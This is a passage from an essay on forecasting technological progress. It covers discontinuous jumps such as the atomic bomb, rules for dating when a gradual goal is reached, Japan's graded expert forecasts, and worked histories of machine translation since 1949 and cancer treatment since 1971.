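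Steady progress can also look like a leap when the records of intermediate steps are lost. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear in the data as jumps of more than a thousand years each, but AI Impacts suspects that it doesn't know what came before them. It left both out of its total of 88 jumps. It counted Columbus's second voyage as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but didn't class the jump as robust. The jump was that large mainly because his first crossing, made before he knew where he was going, was slow.

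The assumed shape of the earlier trend matters more than either of these. For the 1919 flight, the researchers assumed that liners had been gaining a fixed number of knots each year. If the liners' speed had grown by a fixed percentage instead, the same records would give a jump of about 100 years, right at the cut-off for a large one. The jump for the 1858 cable would fall from 2,085 years to about 200. The jump for the 1866 cable would fall from 1,335 years to about 12, because the gain made in 1858 would then count as part of a very rapid earlier trend. Growth in ship size had been accelerating, and allowing for that reduces the *Great Eastern*'s jump from around 400 years to 11 or 13.

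The atomic bomb is a jump whatever shape of trend the forecaster assumes. An early calculation by Grace (2015) gave about 6,000 years, and AI Impacts says that dropping gunpowder from the data or assuming a straight line still gives more than 3,000. A straight line through the two records used above gives 3.8 million years. The estimates vary too much for the exact number to mean much, but all of them are far above the 100-year mark.

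AI Impacts also found jumps much more often in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures close to the purpose of the work, such as the cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 product features had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while the six measures closer to purpose had two jumps in total, neither of them large. The samples are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that builders can make one feature extreme by sacrificing others, as Brunel did with a ship too big to fill. A measure of overall usefulness would include what they gave up.

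With so many measures available, someone who wants a smooth trend can usually find one. An anonymous reader made this complaint when AI Impacts cross-posted an article on patterns in technological progress to LessWrong. The reader thought comparing bombs by their cost was a way to explain away an obvious break in history. The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to someone who wants to find a jump. A forecaster can reduce the problem by deciding which measure matters for the question before looking at the records. A general who wants to know whether one aircraft can destroy a city needs explosive power per kilogram, and a finance ministry choosing between arsenals needs the cost.

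### Whether physics would have been a better guide

The same reader argued that a forecaster should have ignored the trend in explosives and looked at the masses of atoms. A nucleus weighs slightly less than its protons and neutrons would separately, and the missing mass corresponds to the energy that binds them together. Medium-sized nuclei are more tightly bound than uranium, so splitting a uranium nucleus releases energy. It releases about 200 million electronvolts, compared with a few electronvolts per molecule in a chemical reaction. A forecaster could therefore have used atomic masses, but not studies of TNT, to estimate how powerful a nuclear explosive might be.

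This objection is right about the size of the jump. Physicists knew that atoms held enormous energy decades before the discovery of fission in 1938, as Science News' *How understanding nature made the atomic bomb inevitable* (2020) recounts. H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel by 1914, and Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) traced the idea to a 1909 book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy. In 1940, two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a five-kilogram uranium bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium and released the equivalent of about 20,000 tons of TNT. Extending the old trend to 1945 would have given an explosive less than twice as powerful as TNT.

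But binding energy sets an upper limit, and a first version can fall far below it. By Grace's figures, completely splitting a kilogram of uranium would release about 17.5 million times as much energy as exploding a kilogram of TNT. Fat Man released 4,500 times as much energy as TNT per kilogram, counting the bomb's total weight. Weapons reached 5 million times by 1960, so the limit predicted what engineers would achieve after 15 years of development much better than it predicted the first bomb's performance.

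*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) notes that the first laser, built in 1960, didn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. Replying to the objector, Korzekwa argued that the laser's physical advantage over other light sources was at least as great as the bomb's over TNT. The brightness of artificial light had been doubling about every ten years before 1960, and then doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. The laser's advantage therefore appeared as rapid growth, with no large jump at the start. Korzekwa thinks the laser and the bomb differed because of cost, since anyone could build a bad laser cheaply and improve it, while the Manhattan Project had so little uranium and plutonium that its first devices had to work as weapons.

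The objector answered that the Hiroshima bomb was a crude design, with hardly any moving parts, but was vastly more powerful than any conventional bomb. Korzekwa called this a fair point. Physics seems to have made a large jump very likely once anyone could build a nuclear weapon at all, but the same kind of reasoning would probably have misled someone about the first laser.

Atomic masses also couldn't be used to predict when an atomic bomb would be built. Soddy's readers could work out that a kilogram of the right material held as much energy as thousands of tons of explosive, but they had no way to release it, and nobody knew when or whether anyone would find one. Wells set his atomic war in 1956, 11 years after atomic bombs were first used.

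## Choosing an end date for a goal reached by degrees

Karl Benz built a car with a combustion engine in 1885, and Americans were still adding to their stock of cars 129 years later. In between, the car gradually went from an experiment to something ordinary families owned. That change had no natural threshold like the one in a chain reaction, and no academy defined success beforehand, as one did for fusion. A forecaster who wants to measure how long the car took therefore has to choose a rule for the end date.

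### Five end-date rules

Most of the rules that researchers use belong to one of five kinds, which answer different questions.

| End-date rule | Question it answers | Result for the car in the US |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Is it possible? | 1885 (in Germany) |
| First commercial sale | When could someone buy one? | 1890s, or 1908 in the data of Gross and colleagues |
| Parity with the older method | When was it worth switching? | Depends on the measure |
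| Fixed share of the market | When did it start to matter to the country? | 1954, at 20% of the peak number |
| Saturation | When was the change complete? | Not by 2014 |

A first demonstration usually leaves a dated record, and later changes in prices, laws or tastes can't change that date. But almost every incremental goal was met in some cruder form before the famous demonstration, so someone still has to decide what counts as working. A demonstration can also have no consequences for decades. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, date the first applications of wind power and the electric bicycle to the 1890s, almost a century before continuous commercial production began in Denmark and China respectively.

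A first sale shows that somebody thought the technology was worth paying for, and firms' catalogues and advertisements show when it happened. But selling a single bad, expensive unit is enough to meet this standard. Gross and colleagues define market introduction as the year a product first became commercially available, but for the American car they chose 1908, when Ford started making the Model T, even though American firms had been selling cars since the 1890s. The choice is understandable, because the industry grew quickly only after 1907, but it dates the first important sale instead of the first sale.

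Parity means that the new technology does the job as well as whatever people used before, or as cheaply, or both. This comes closest to the decision a buyer faces. Davidson's definition of AGI is a parity rule, since it requires programs to match a human at no greater cost. But a new technology can be better on one measure and worse on another. A car of 1910, for example, was faster than a horse on a good road but much worse in deep mud. The older method may also keep improving in the meantime.

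Parity also works as an end date only if the product replaced an earlier one. Gross and colleagues considered counting a product as widespread once it outsold the one it replaced, but they wanted a definition that would work for all their cases. They class the cash machine, the video recorder and the car as new products, though they accept that one could call the car a replacement for the horse.

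A fixed share of the market shows whether a technology has had much effect, which is usually what governments care about. Researchers disagree about how large the share should be. Bento and Wilson use 2.5% of potential adopters to mark the end of a technology's early phase, and others have chosen figures from 1% to 50%. Researchers also disagree about what to measure the share against. The energy historian Vaclav Smil times a new fuel until it supplies 25% of the world's energy. Nuclear power has never come near that, so by Smil's rule its transition is incomplete. Gross and colleagues compare a power source with its own peak, and by that measure nuclear power was in widespread use in France by 1980.

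Saturation, the point where growth levels off, is a suitable end date for a historian who wants to know how long a whole transition took. Bento and Wilson cite Arnulf Grubler's finding that new energy sources have taken 80 to 130 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual share worldwide. Saturation is much less useful to a forecaster, because nobody can recognise it until growth has stopped, and most recent technologies would have no end date.

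### From invention to widespread use

Gross and colleagues wanted to know how soon a new low-carbon technology could make a real difference to emissions, so they needed a late end date. They searched the research literature for successful products with good enough records and found 13. They counted from the year someone first conceived the product and tested it at laboratory scale. Development ended when the product went on sale or, for a power source, when the first commercial plant supplied the grid. Deployment ended when the product reached 20% of its peak, measured in installed capacity for a power source. They say there is no right threshold and that 15% or even 50% would also be defensible.

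| Technology and market | Development (years) | Deployment (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television, worldwide | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Cash machine, UK | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| LED light, UK | 10 | 14 so far | 24 so far |
| Video recorder, UK | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery, worldwide | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Mobile phone, US | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, UK | 5 | 27 | 32 |
| Nuclear power, France | 18 | 21 | 39 |
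| Wind power, Denmark | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Cathode-ray television, US | 26 | 18 | 44 |
| Gas turbine power station, UK | 26 | 20 | 46 |
| Solar power, Germany | 37 | 18 | 55 |
| Car, US | 23 | 46 | 69 |

(Television takes 44 years here because the clock starts with the working display of 1912, not the proposal of 1908.)

The totals range from 20 years to almost 70. Development and deployment each have a median of 18 years, and development accounts for 47% of the combined years in the table. Its share varies by product, from 16% for the compact fluorescent bulb to 70% for the video recorder.

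Even the split within one row can depend on judgment. European rules restricted the use of gas in power stations from 1975 to 1990, and Gross and colleagues count those 15 years as deployment. British gas turbine stations of this type began commercial operation only in 1990. Counting deployment from that year shortens it from 20 years to five and lowers the median deployment time for the whole sample from 18 years to 16.

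The car's 69 years surprised Gross and colleagues, since Americans took to cars so quickly in the early twentieth century. The figure is high because it is based on a recent peak. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, the most on record, and first passed a fifth of that number in 1954, when they had 53 million. Someone applying the same rule in 1954 would have treated 53 million as the peak and chosen the year the country passed about 11 million, in the early 1920s. The car would then have taken less than 40 years. Much of the later growth came from a larger and richer population, which has little to do with how long the car took to develop.

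This means the rule can understate how long newer products take to spread. The number of cathode-ray televisions had already peaked when Gross and colleagues counted them, but LCD televisions were still spreading. If the number of LCD sets keeps rising, the year in which they reached 20% of their peak will move later. By this measure LCD sets took 20 years and cathode-ray sets took 44, but the difference may turn out to be smaller.

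The LED light shows another weakness of the rule. For a product that is still growing, Gross and colleagues use the current number in place of the peak. Applied literally, this would make the LED light a finished case, because anything that grows from nothing must have passed 20% of its current number earlier. They sensibly classed it as unfinished, since LEDs made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016, but that compares LEDs with all light bulbs, not with their own peak. A product that flopped would also pass the 20% test, because it reached a fifth of its own small peak on the way up. The rule works in this sample only because Gross and colleagues had already picked products they knew to be successful.

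### How long the early phase lasts

Bento and Wilson timed a shorter stretch of a technology's history, which they call the formative phase. It covers the years between the first trials and the point where the technology is well enough established to grow in the market. They looked for the end of this phase in five ways:

- the total number of units built, or the total capacity installed, reaches 10% of its eventual level;
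- the largest single unit reaches 10% of the eventual maximum size;
- the number of firms peaks, or falls by more than 30% from its peak;
- the cost falls by a larger percentage than in any other year;
- 2.5% of potential adopters have adopted the technology.

They also had three possible start dates: the first significant prototype, the first commercial application, and the first product that led to a continuing series.

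All of these are reasonable signs that a technology is getting under way, but they give very different durations. Across 16 energy technologies, the formative phase averaged 22 years when Bento and Wilson used their preferred indicators, from the start of continuing production to 2.5% adoption, and 75 years when they measured from the earliest start date to the latest end date. The start dates account for part of the difference, particularly for wind power and electric bicycles. But the end dates can also vary widely, and for the stationary steam engine they range from 1727 to 1880.

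Five of the technologies also appear in the work of Gross and colleagues, so it is possible to compare three durations for each.

| Technology | Early phase, preferred indicators | Early phase, widest range | Invention to widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 23 | 82 | 69 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | 20 | 27 | 32 |
| Wind power | 15 | 115 | 40 |
| Mobile phone | 14 | 55 | 29 |
| Nuclear power | 13 | 22 | 39 |

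The comparison is rough because Bento and Wilson studied each technology in its first market, which may not be the country Gross and colleagues chose. Still, nuclear power is the fastest of the five in the first two columns but third fastest in the last. Wind power's 115 years exceed its 40 years to widespread use because Bento and Wilson's widest range reaches back to the 1890s, while Gross and colleagues start with a 1957 Danish turbine.

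Bento and Wilson defend their preferred end date by noting that its correlation with the average of the others is 0.95. This is weaker support than it seems, because the technologies date from the eighteenth century to the late twentieth. Almost any two indicators would put them in roughly the same order, even if their dates for each one differed by decades. Bento and Wilson chose their preferred indicators partly because data were available for all but one of the technologies and partly because the results agreed with the other indicators, so they made the choice after seeing the dates. They disclosed this and also published the widest ranges, so readers can judge how much the choice matters.

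Another possible end date is the sales take-off, when sales that have been low for years begin to climb steeply. Bento and Wilson cite a study by Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus of 30 product innovations in the United States. On average, these took 30 years to get from invention to the market, and sales took off 14 years after that. The advantage over using a share of the peak is that a forecaster can recognise a take-off within a few years, without waiting to learn how large the market will become.

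The 30 years from invention to market is far longer than the average of 17 years that Gross and colleagues found for their 13 products, so comparing an average with a median doesn't explain the gap. The two samples contain different products, and the researchers may also have meant different things by "invention". Gross and colleagues count from a laboratory test, and they note that the scientific principle behind a product was often several decades older.

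### Japan's graded forecasts

Researchers who measure how long technologies take usually pick cases that everyone now regards as finished. In Japan, by contrast, experts have written down goals before anyone knew what would happen. About every five years since 1971, a government survey there has asked experts when particular advances will arrive. It uses the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questionnaire at least twice and see a summary of everyone's answers in between, so their opinions tend to converge. The first five surveys each had between 644 and 1,149 topics.

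Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, explains that panels of experts later graded the topics as fully realised, partially realised or not realised. A topic counted as partially realised if only some of its content had come true, or if it had come true from some points of view but not all. The table shows the grades about 20 years after each survey, taken from *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, a study by Japan's Institute for Future Technology (未来工学研究所).

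| Survey | Year of grading | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised | Success rate if partial counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% |

Counting partial realisation raises the surveys' success rates from 10–28% to 64–84%. The first survey has the highest rate when only full realisation counts, but the lowest when partial realisation counts too.

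The fifth survey's 10% is low enough to need checking. Yokoo, who worked at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which ran that survey, reports that around 70% of the topics from all five surveys had come true at least partially by 2009. That fits the 68% for the fifth survey, but Yokoo doesn't say how many topics came true fully and how many only partially. The Institute for Future Technology writes in its commentary that few of the fifth survey's topics had fully come true. So the 68% is well supported and the 10% is probably about right, though the exact split comes only from the institute's chart.

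The 64% for the first survey has better support, since NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* reports the same figure. But the graders looked at only 530 of the 644 topics, and they seem to have included topics forecast for 1992 or later only if those had already come true. If so, about 53% of the full list had come true at least partially. Counting topics that weren't due yet as failures would be unfair, but including only the ones that came true early is generous to the forecasters.

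The share of full realisations may have fallen because the topics changed, rather than because the forecasters got worse. The Institute for Future Technology says that topics about widespread use are hard to grade, because they depend on social conditions, and often end up as partially realised. A panel can easily check a fifth-survey topic about a storage device that writes more than a gigabyte per second, but it is much harder to check one about the "widespread use" of an electronic library if nobody has said how many people must use it. The share of topics about widespread use rose from 19% in the first survey to 27% in the fifth. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because the share was even higher in the third survey, at 31%, and twice as many of that survey's topics fully came true.

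The partial grade also covers different situations. A later study, 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), graded 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again found that about 70% had come true at least partially. The graders separated topics with several parts, only some of which had come true, from topics that had come true to some extent but were unclearly defined. More time or research may complete a topic that is missing a part, but an unclearly defined topic will stay partially realised until somebody sets a threshold.

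Yokoo lists 13 topics from the fifth survey that arrived more than five years ahead of the forecast. One is "artificial intelligence technology that mimics the thought process in the brain", which the experts had expected in 2017 and the panel judged partially realised at the end of 2009. The panel gave all 13 this partial grade, so none had arrived under a rule that requires full realisation.

Standards can also rise after a goal has been reached. Early surveys asked about a nationwide emergency medical service, which Yokoo considers Japan to have basically achieved. Yet the ninth survey, in 2010, included another topic on emergency care, about evening out differences between regions, with a forecast of 2021. Yokoo suggests that a system once thought adequate can become inadequate as society changes. A forecaster who relied on present-day opinion would date the goal later than one who used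 the 1971 wording.

These surveys cover thousands of topics and give a forecast year for most of them, but the graders recorded only whether a topic had come true by the time they looked, so their results don't show how long each one took. They didn't compare the forecast years with the actual ones because, as Yokoo explains, it was sometimes too difficult to determine when a topic had been realised.

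The end date for sequencing the human genome depends on what counts as finished. In the fifth survey, experts expected the sequence of "all DNA bases in human chromosomes" by 2010. The Human Genome Project announced in 2003 that it had finished, which would make the forecast seven years too late. If "all" means every base, the forecast was at least 12 years too early.

### A working rule

A forecaster should fix the end-date rule before looking up any dates. Otherwise they may choose, perhaps without noticing, the rule that gives the answer they expect. The rule should specify a measure, a level and a place, and how to treat cases that haven't reached that level. "The first year in which 20% of American households owned one" is better than "20% of the peak", because anyone could have applied it at the time. A product that hasn't reached 20% should stay on the list as unfinished, with the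 number of years so far, as the LED light does.

The rule for choosing an end date should depend on the question. To get a base rate for AGI in Davidson's sense, past cases should be dated by when the new technology matched the older method, or by something close to that. Using first demonstrations would make past development look too fast, and using saturation would make it look too slow.

The same rule then has to apply to every item on the list, because a forecaster who sets a separate threshold for each technology can influence the result each time. There is a reasonable case for separate thresholds, since technologies differ. When the energy researcher Peter Lund compared 11 energy technologies, he set the full market at anything from 1% to 50%, partly because sources such as wind can't easily supply a whole grid. Even so, if a rule makes no sense for some item, as market share makes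 none for the atomic bomb, leaving that item out of the calculation is better than giving it its own rule.

Finally, the forecaster should report results under at least two rules, one early and one late. Japan's surveys have come to do this. NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) asked experts to date each topic's technological realisation anywhere in the world and its social realisation, when the result would be available in Japan as products and services. The two dates can be ten years apart. NISTEP's *「科学技術予測調査の実施について」 参考資料* (2018) gives 2017 and 2027 as the 2005 survey's forecasts for practical quantum cryptography, which uses quantum physics to protect messages.

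The choice of rule doesn't matter much if a planner would make the same decision with either duration. Otherwise, the planner needs to determine which of the two events the decision depends on before using either number.

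## Dating machine translation and the cure for cancer

Neither machine translation nor the cure for cancer has an agreed completion date, but each has a reasonably clear start. In July 1949 Warren Weaver, a director at the Rockefeller Foundation, sent colleagues a memorandum proposing that computers translate between languages. In December 1971 President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which greatly expanded American cancer research. Depending on what counts as completion, each goal was either reached in about five years or remains unfinished after more than half a century.

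### From Weaver's memorandum to free web translation

In the document that started the field, Weaver compared translation to codebreaking and suggested treating a Russian article as an English one in code. He thought perfect translation was almost certainly unattainable, but that a process with only "X per cent" error was almost certainly attainable. He gave no value for X, the error threshold.

The first public demonstration of machine translation took place on 7 January 1954 at IBM's headquarters in New York. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes the program, which IBM built with linguists from Georgetown University. It had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings. One rule, for example, chose between "angle" and "coal" as the meaning of the Russian stem *ugl-* by checking the ending that followed. An operator who knew no Russian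 typed in more than 60 Russian sentences, mostly about organic chemistry, and the machine printed English translations.

Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be translating several languages in important fields. But the program worked only because its designers had chosen the sentences. None was a question or contained a negative, and no Russian word had more than two English equivalents. When Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 method for a few months, then dropped it.

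Neil Macdonald, a journalist writing at the time, called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk" flight, after the place where the Wright brothers flew. The comparison is fair in terms of scale, since both were short and neither was useful. But the Wrights extended their flights from 59 seconds to 39 minutes in two years by improving the same kind of machine, while adding words to the 1954 program would not have produced a general translator. This is a good reason to accept 1903 as the end date for flight but not 1954 for translation.

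In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the US government, concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. Most American funding then ended. According to Hutchins, one of ALPAC's main arguments was that people had to edit the output extensively. The committee pointed out that the 1954 sentences had needed no editing, while the output of later Georgetown systems did. Hutchins considers this comparison a mistake, because the later systems had to translate texts that nobody had picked for them. Someone who looked only at the quality of the output would have concluded that machine translation got worse after 1954.

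Machine translation first became useful for undemanding jobs. From 1977 a Canadian system called Météo translated weather forecasts from English into French every day, which was feasible because forecasts use a small vocabulary and repeat the same phrases. In December 1997 the search engine AltaVista put a free translator, Babel Fish, on the web. Its output was often comical, but readers could usually tell what a foreign page was about. Google launched a free service in 2006 and reported more than 500 million users ten years later.

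In 2016 Google began switching to neural machine translation, in which a network trained on translated texts handles a whole sentence at once instead of joining up phrases. Google described its system as "bridging the gap" between human and machine translation. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) lists this among several bold claims from those years. Machine translation still fell some way short of ALPAC's standard, because people had to correct the output before using it for anything important. But it had been good enough since 1997 for readers who only wanted the gist of a page in French or German.

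### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that Microsoft's system had matched professional translators on a standard set of news texts. They also found it significantly better than amateur translators recruited online, so whether a system has reached human parity depends partly on which translators it is compared with.

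By their definition, the machine had reached parity if the difference between people's scores for its translations and for professionals' translations was not statistically significant. This makes parity easier to claim with a smaller test, which may fail to detect a real difference. Differences are also hard to detect because people who score translations disagree a great deal. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Tencent, ten annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of about 16 points. With that much disagreement, a test that compared one human and one machine translation of each of 100 texts, with one score for each translation, would need a gap of more than four points to reach significance. With 2,000 texts, a gap of one point would be enough.

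Critics mostly objected that the raters had judged sentences in isolation. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked people to choose between human and machine translations, shown either as single sentences or as whole documents. They preferred the human translations more strongly when they read whole documents. Some errors are hard or impossible to see in a single sentence. If a system spells a politician's name two ways in two paragraphs, for example, each sentence looks fine by itself.

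*Attaining the Unattainable?* also noted that some of the Chinese test articles were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. When the test included only articles originally written in Chinese, the evidence suggested that machine translation had not reached parity with human translation.

The document test is closer to what most people mean by matching a professional, because translators normally work on whole documents, not sentences in random order. Microsoft's result may well still hold for the sentences and raters in its own test.

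### Results from 2025 and 2026

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main public test every year. Its 2025 round met both of these objections, because annotators saw whole documents and every text was in its original language. The organisers also chose texts that were hard to translate. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that professional human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them, compared with seven of 11 the year before. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, matched or beat the human translation in ten pairs.

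| Translation from English into | Human translation, score out of 100 | Best system, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

(Different annotators scored each language, so the scores are comparable only within a row.)

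One of the ten pairs in which the machine equalled or beat the human involves Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. The human and machine translations both scored below 10 out of 100, and Kocmi and colleagues call the quality largely unusable. Systems often produced Swahili instead of Maasai. Under a parity rule, this counts as a success, so a sensible threshold also needs a minimum level of quality.

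Professionals produced the human translations in the test, but the translations had not been checked to the standard a publisher or a court would want. The scores are also noisy. For Chinese, two annotators' scores for the same texts had a correlation of only 0.23, and a single person judged all the Czech-to-German translations. Still, these weaknesses do not easily explain the results for Russian and Chinese. For Serbian, a researcher with translation experience rescored 40 documents and again put Gemini ahead of the human translator, although the human had produced slightly more passages of idiomatic Serbian.

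Systems have improved since then, particularly in languages with little training data. *Hy-MT3* reports that Tencent's new model scored about 92 out of 100 on 64 such languages, while the previous model scored between 64 and 68. However, AI models did the scoring, and the test texts have been public since 2022, so the training data may have included them.

Automatic scoring can also go badly wrong in these languages. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used scoring programs to choose the best of many machine translations for WMT's 2026 test, in which ten language pairs had no human translation to compare against. For 54 of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, the programs chose text in another language, nearly always Russian, because they rated fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. Kanojia and colleagues had to add a language check to stop this.

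Professional translators still have work where mistakes have serious consequences, as in contracts and court documents, and in languages that the systems translate poorly. Much of their other work is now correcting machine output, the same task that ALPAC complained about in 1966. Tencent found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of its previous model's outputs on 5,000 real-world samples, and missing or added content in 21%. Its new model reduced the rate of missing or added content by about three quarters, to between 5% and 6%. That error rate is fine for reading a news article, but a lawyer would still want someone to check a contract.

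| Threshold for machine translation | Date reached | Years from 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| A computer translates sentences chosen for it | 1954 | 5 |
| Daily use in one narrow field (Canadian weather forecasts) | 1977 | 28 |
| Free translation for anyone on the web | 1997 | 48 |
| No significant difference from professionals on single sentences of Chinese–English news | 2018, disputed | 69 |
| Level with or ahead of professionals on whole documents, in most language pairs tested | By 2025 | At most 76 |
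| The same in every language pair tested | Not by 2025 | More than 76 |
| Good enough to use unchecked for any purpose, in any language | Not yet | 77 so far |

### Cancer since 1971

In January 1971 Nixon asked Congress to put the same kind of effort into curing cancer that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. Both achievements were binary milestones. A congressional resolution of the previous year had set the country's bicentennial in 1976 as the deadline for conquering cancer, but nobody had said what would count as conquering it.

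Death rates are one possible measure. Cancer mostly kills older people, and the American population has aged, so statisticians calculate what the rate would be if the mix of ages had stayed the same. This age-adjusted rate was about 199 deaths a year per 100,000 people in the early 1970s and peaked at about 215 in 1991. By 2023 it had fallen 34% from the peak, according to The ASCO Post, which makes it about 142. That is a little under 30% below the early 1970s level, which the rate did not get back to until around 2000.

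In *Cancer statistics, 2026*, American Cancer Society researchers estimate that the decline in cancer mortality since 1991 has prevented 4.8 million deaths. They attribute the decline largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Less smoking prevents cancer but doesn't cure anyone who has it, so its share of the decline wouldn't count towards a cure.

The other common measure is five-year survival. The American Cancer Society (2026) gives it as 50% in the mid-1970s and 70% in the latest figure, which covers people diagnosed from 2015 to 2021. The measure compares patients' survival with that of similar people in the general population, so that deaths from other causes don't distort it.

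Earlier diagnosis can raise the five-year survival rate without anyone living longer. Suppose a man's cancer will kill him at 70 whatever his doctors do. If they find it at 67, when he has symptoms, he dies within five years of diagnosis. If a scan finds it at 63, he counts as a five-year survivor, but he still dies at 70. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias.

Screening can also find tumours that would never have caused harm. If 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 50 of them survive five years, the five-year survival rate is 50%. If screening then finds harmless tumours in another 50 people, all of whom survive, the rate rises to 100 out of 150, or 67%, with as many deaths as before. Something similar happened in South Korea, where thyroid cancer diagnoses rose about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011 as screening spread, while deaths barely changed.

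This kind of illusion can't explain all of the American improvement, because death rates fell too. Myeloma, a blood cancer, offers better evidence that treatment has improved, because doctors don't routinely screen for it. Its five-year survival has risen from 32% to 62% since the mid-1990s, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). Click2Houston (2026), reporting on the same research, said survival rose from 17% to 35% for cancers that had already spread to distant parts of the body when doctors found them. Better scans may explain some of that rise, because they detect small spread that doctors would once have missed. This moves relatively healthy patients into the "distant" group and raises its average survival.

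### Cancers with a near-datable cure

Cancer is hundreds of diseases, and a few of them have something close to a cure date. Before the mid-1970s, testicular cancer that had spread killed most of the men who had it. In 1977 Lawrence Einhorn and John Donohue of Indiana University published results for a drug combination that included cisplatin, and most of their patients recovered. The cure could be dated anywhere from 1974, when the trial began, to 1978, when American regulators approved cisplatin, but that range is narrow compared with the range of dates argued for machine translation.

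The date of the cure for testicular cancer is fairly clear because one combination of drugs accounted for most of the change. The cancer also usually comes back within a few years if it comes back at all, so doctors soon knew that the patients were cured. Breast cancer can return after 20 years, so a woman who is well five years after treatment may not be cured. Survival of childhood leukaemia rose from under 10% in the 1960s to around 90% through many adjustments to the drugs and doses, and no single year stands out.

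American regulators approved imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia in 2001. The drug gave many patients a nearly normal life expectancy, but most have to keep taking it or a similar drug. Whether 2001 is the date of a cure depends on whether lifelong control counts as a cure. The same question applies to cancer in general, which the American Cancer Society describes as becoming "more of a treatable chronic disease".

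In 1956, 15 years before the start date, doctors in the United States reported that the drug methotrexate could clear choriocarcinoma, a rare cancer that begins in the placenta, after it had spread. The goal "cure a cancer that has spread" had therefore already been met by 1971.

| Threshold for cancer | Date reached | Years from 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of US patients survive five years | Mid-1970s | About 4 |
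| Drugs cure most men whose testicular cancer has spread | 1977 | 6 |
| US death rate begins a lasting fall | After 1991 | 20 |
| 70% of US patients survive five years | Patients diagnosed 2015–2021 | 44 to 50 |
| US death rate falls to half its 1991 peak | Not yet | 55 so far |
| Treatment cures most patients with every common cancer | Not yet | 55 so far |

The last threshold is a long way off. Five-year survival is only 28% for lung cancer and 22% for liver cancer, although both have risen a lot since the mid-1990s.

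### Replacing a vague goal with datable parts

A forecaster can split machine translation and the cure for cancer into narrower goals, as with the human genome, if each goal specifies the task, the people or texts it covers, a measure and the level to reach. For example, "cure cancer" could become "90% of children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia survive five years", and "machine translation" could become "professional translators who read whole news articles score the machine's Icelandic at least as high as a colleague's".

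Choosing the parts after seeing how they turned out can bias the estimate. Nobody in 1971 knew that testicular cancer would be among the first cancers to become curable. Someone who lists it today because it has a clear date is selecting a success, and will conclude that cancers take about six years to cure. It would be fairer to take the ten cancers that killed the most Americans in 1971 and ask when each reached the same survival rate, which several would still not have done.

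The parts of one goal aren't independent cases either. The seven rows in the translation table share the same computers, researchers and lean years after 1966, so they provide much less evidence about technology in general than seven unrelated inventions would. They are mainly useful for matching a forecast to a similar milestone. Someone forecasting a tool that lawyers will trust without checking learns little from the 48 years it took to get free web translation.

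### Thresholds that move

The thresholds in the translation table get harder from top to bottom, and people mostly began to care about each one only after machines had met, or nearly met, the one before. Läubli and colleagues called for tests on whole documents because machines had become good enough at sentences. Kocmi and colleagues chose harder texts in 2025 for a similar reason. In *HardMTBench*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 22 systems scored within eight points of one another on a standard Chinese–English test, and built a harder one from finance, medicine, law and science. WMT's (2026) rules for the 2026 round also require systems to follow instructions, such as using a formal tone, keeping to a glossary or reproducing a writer's "yuhuuuuuu", and count ignoring an instruction as a translation error.

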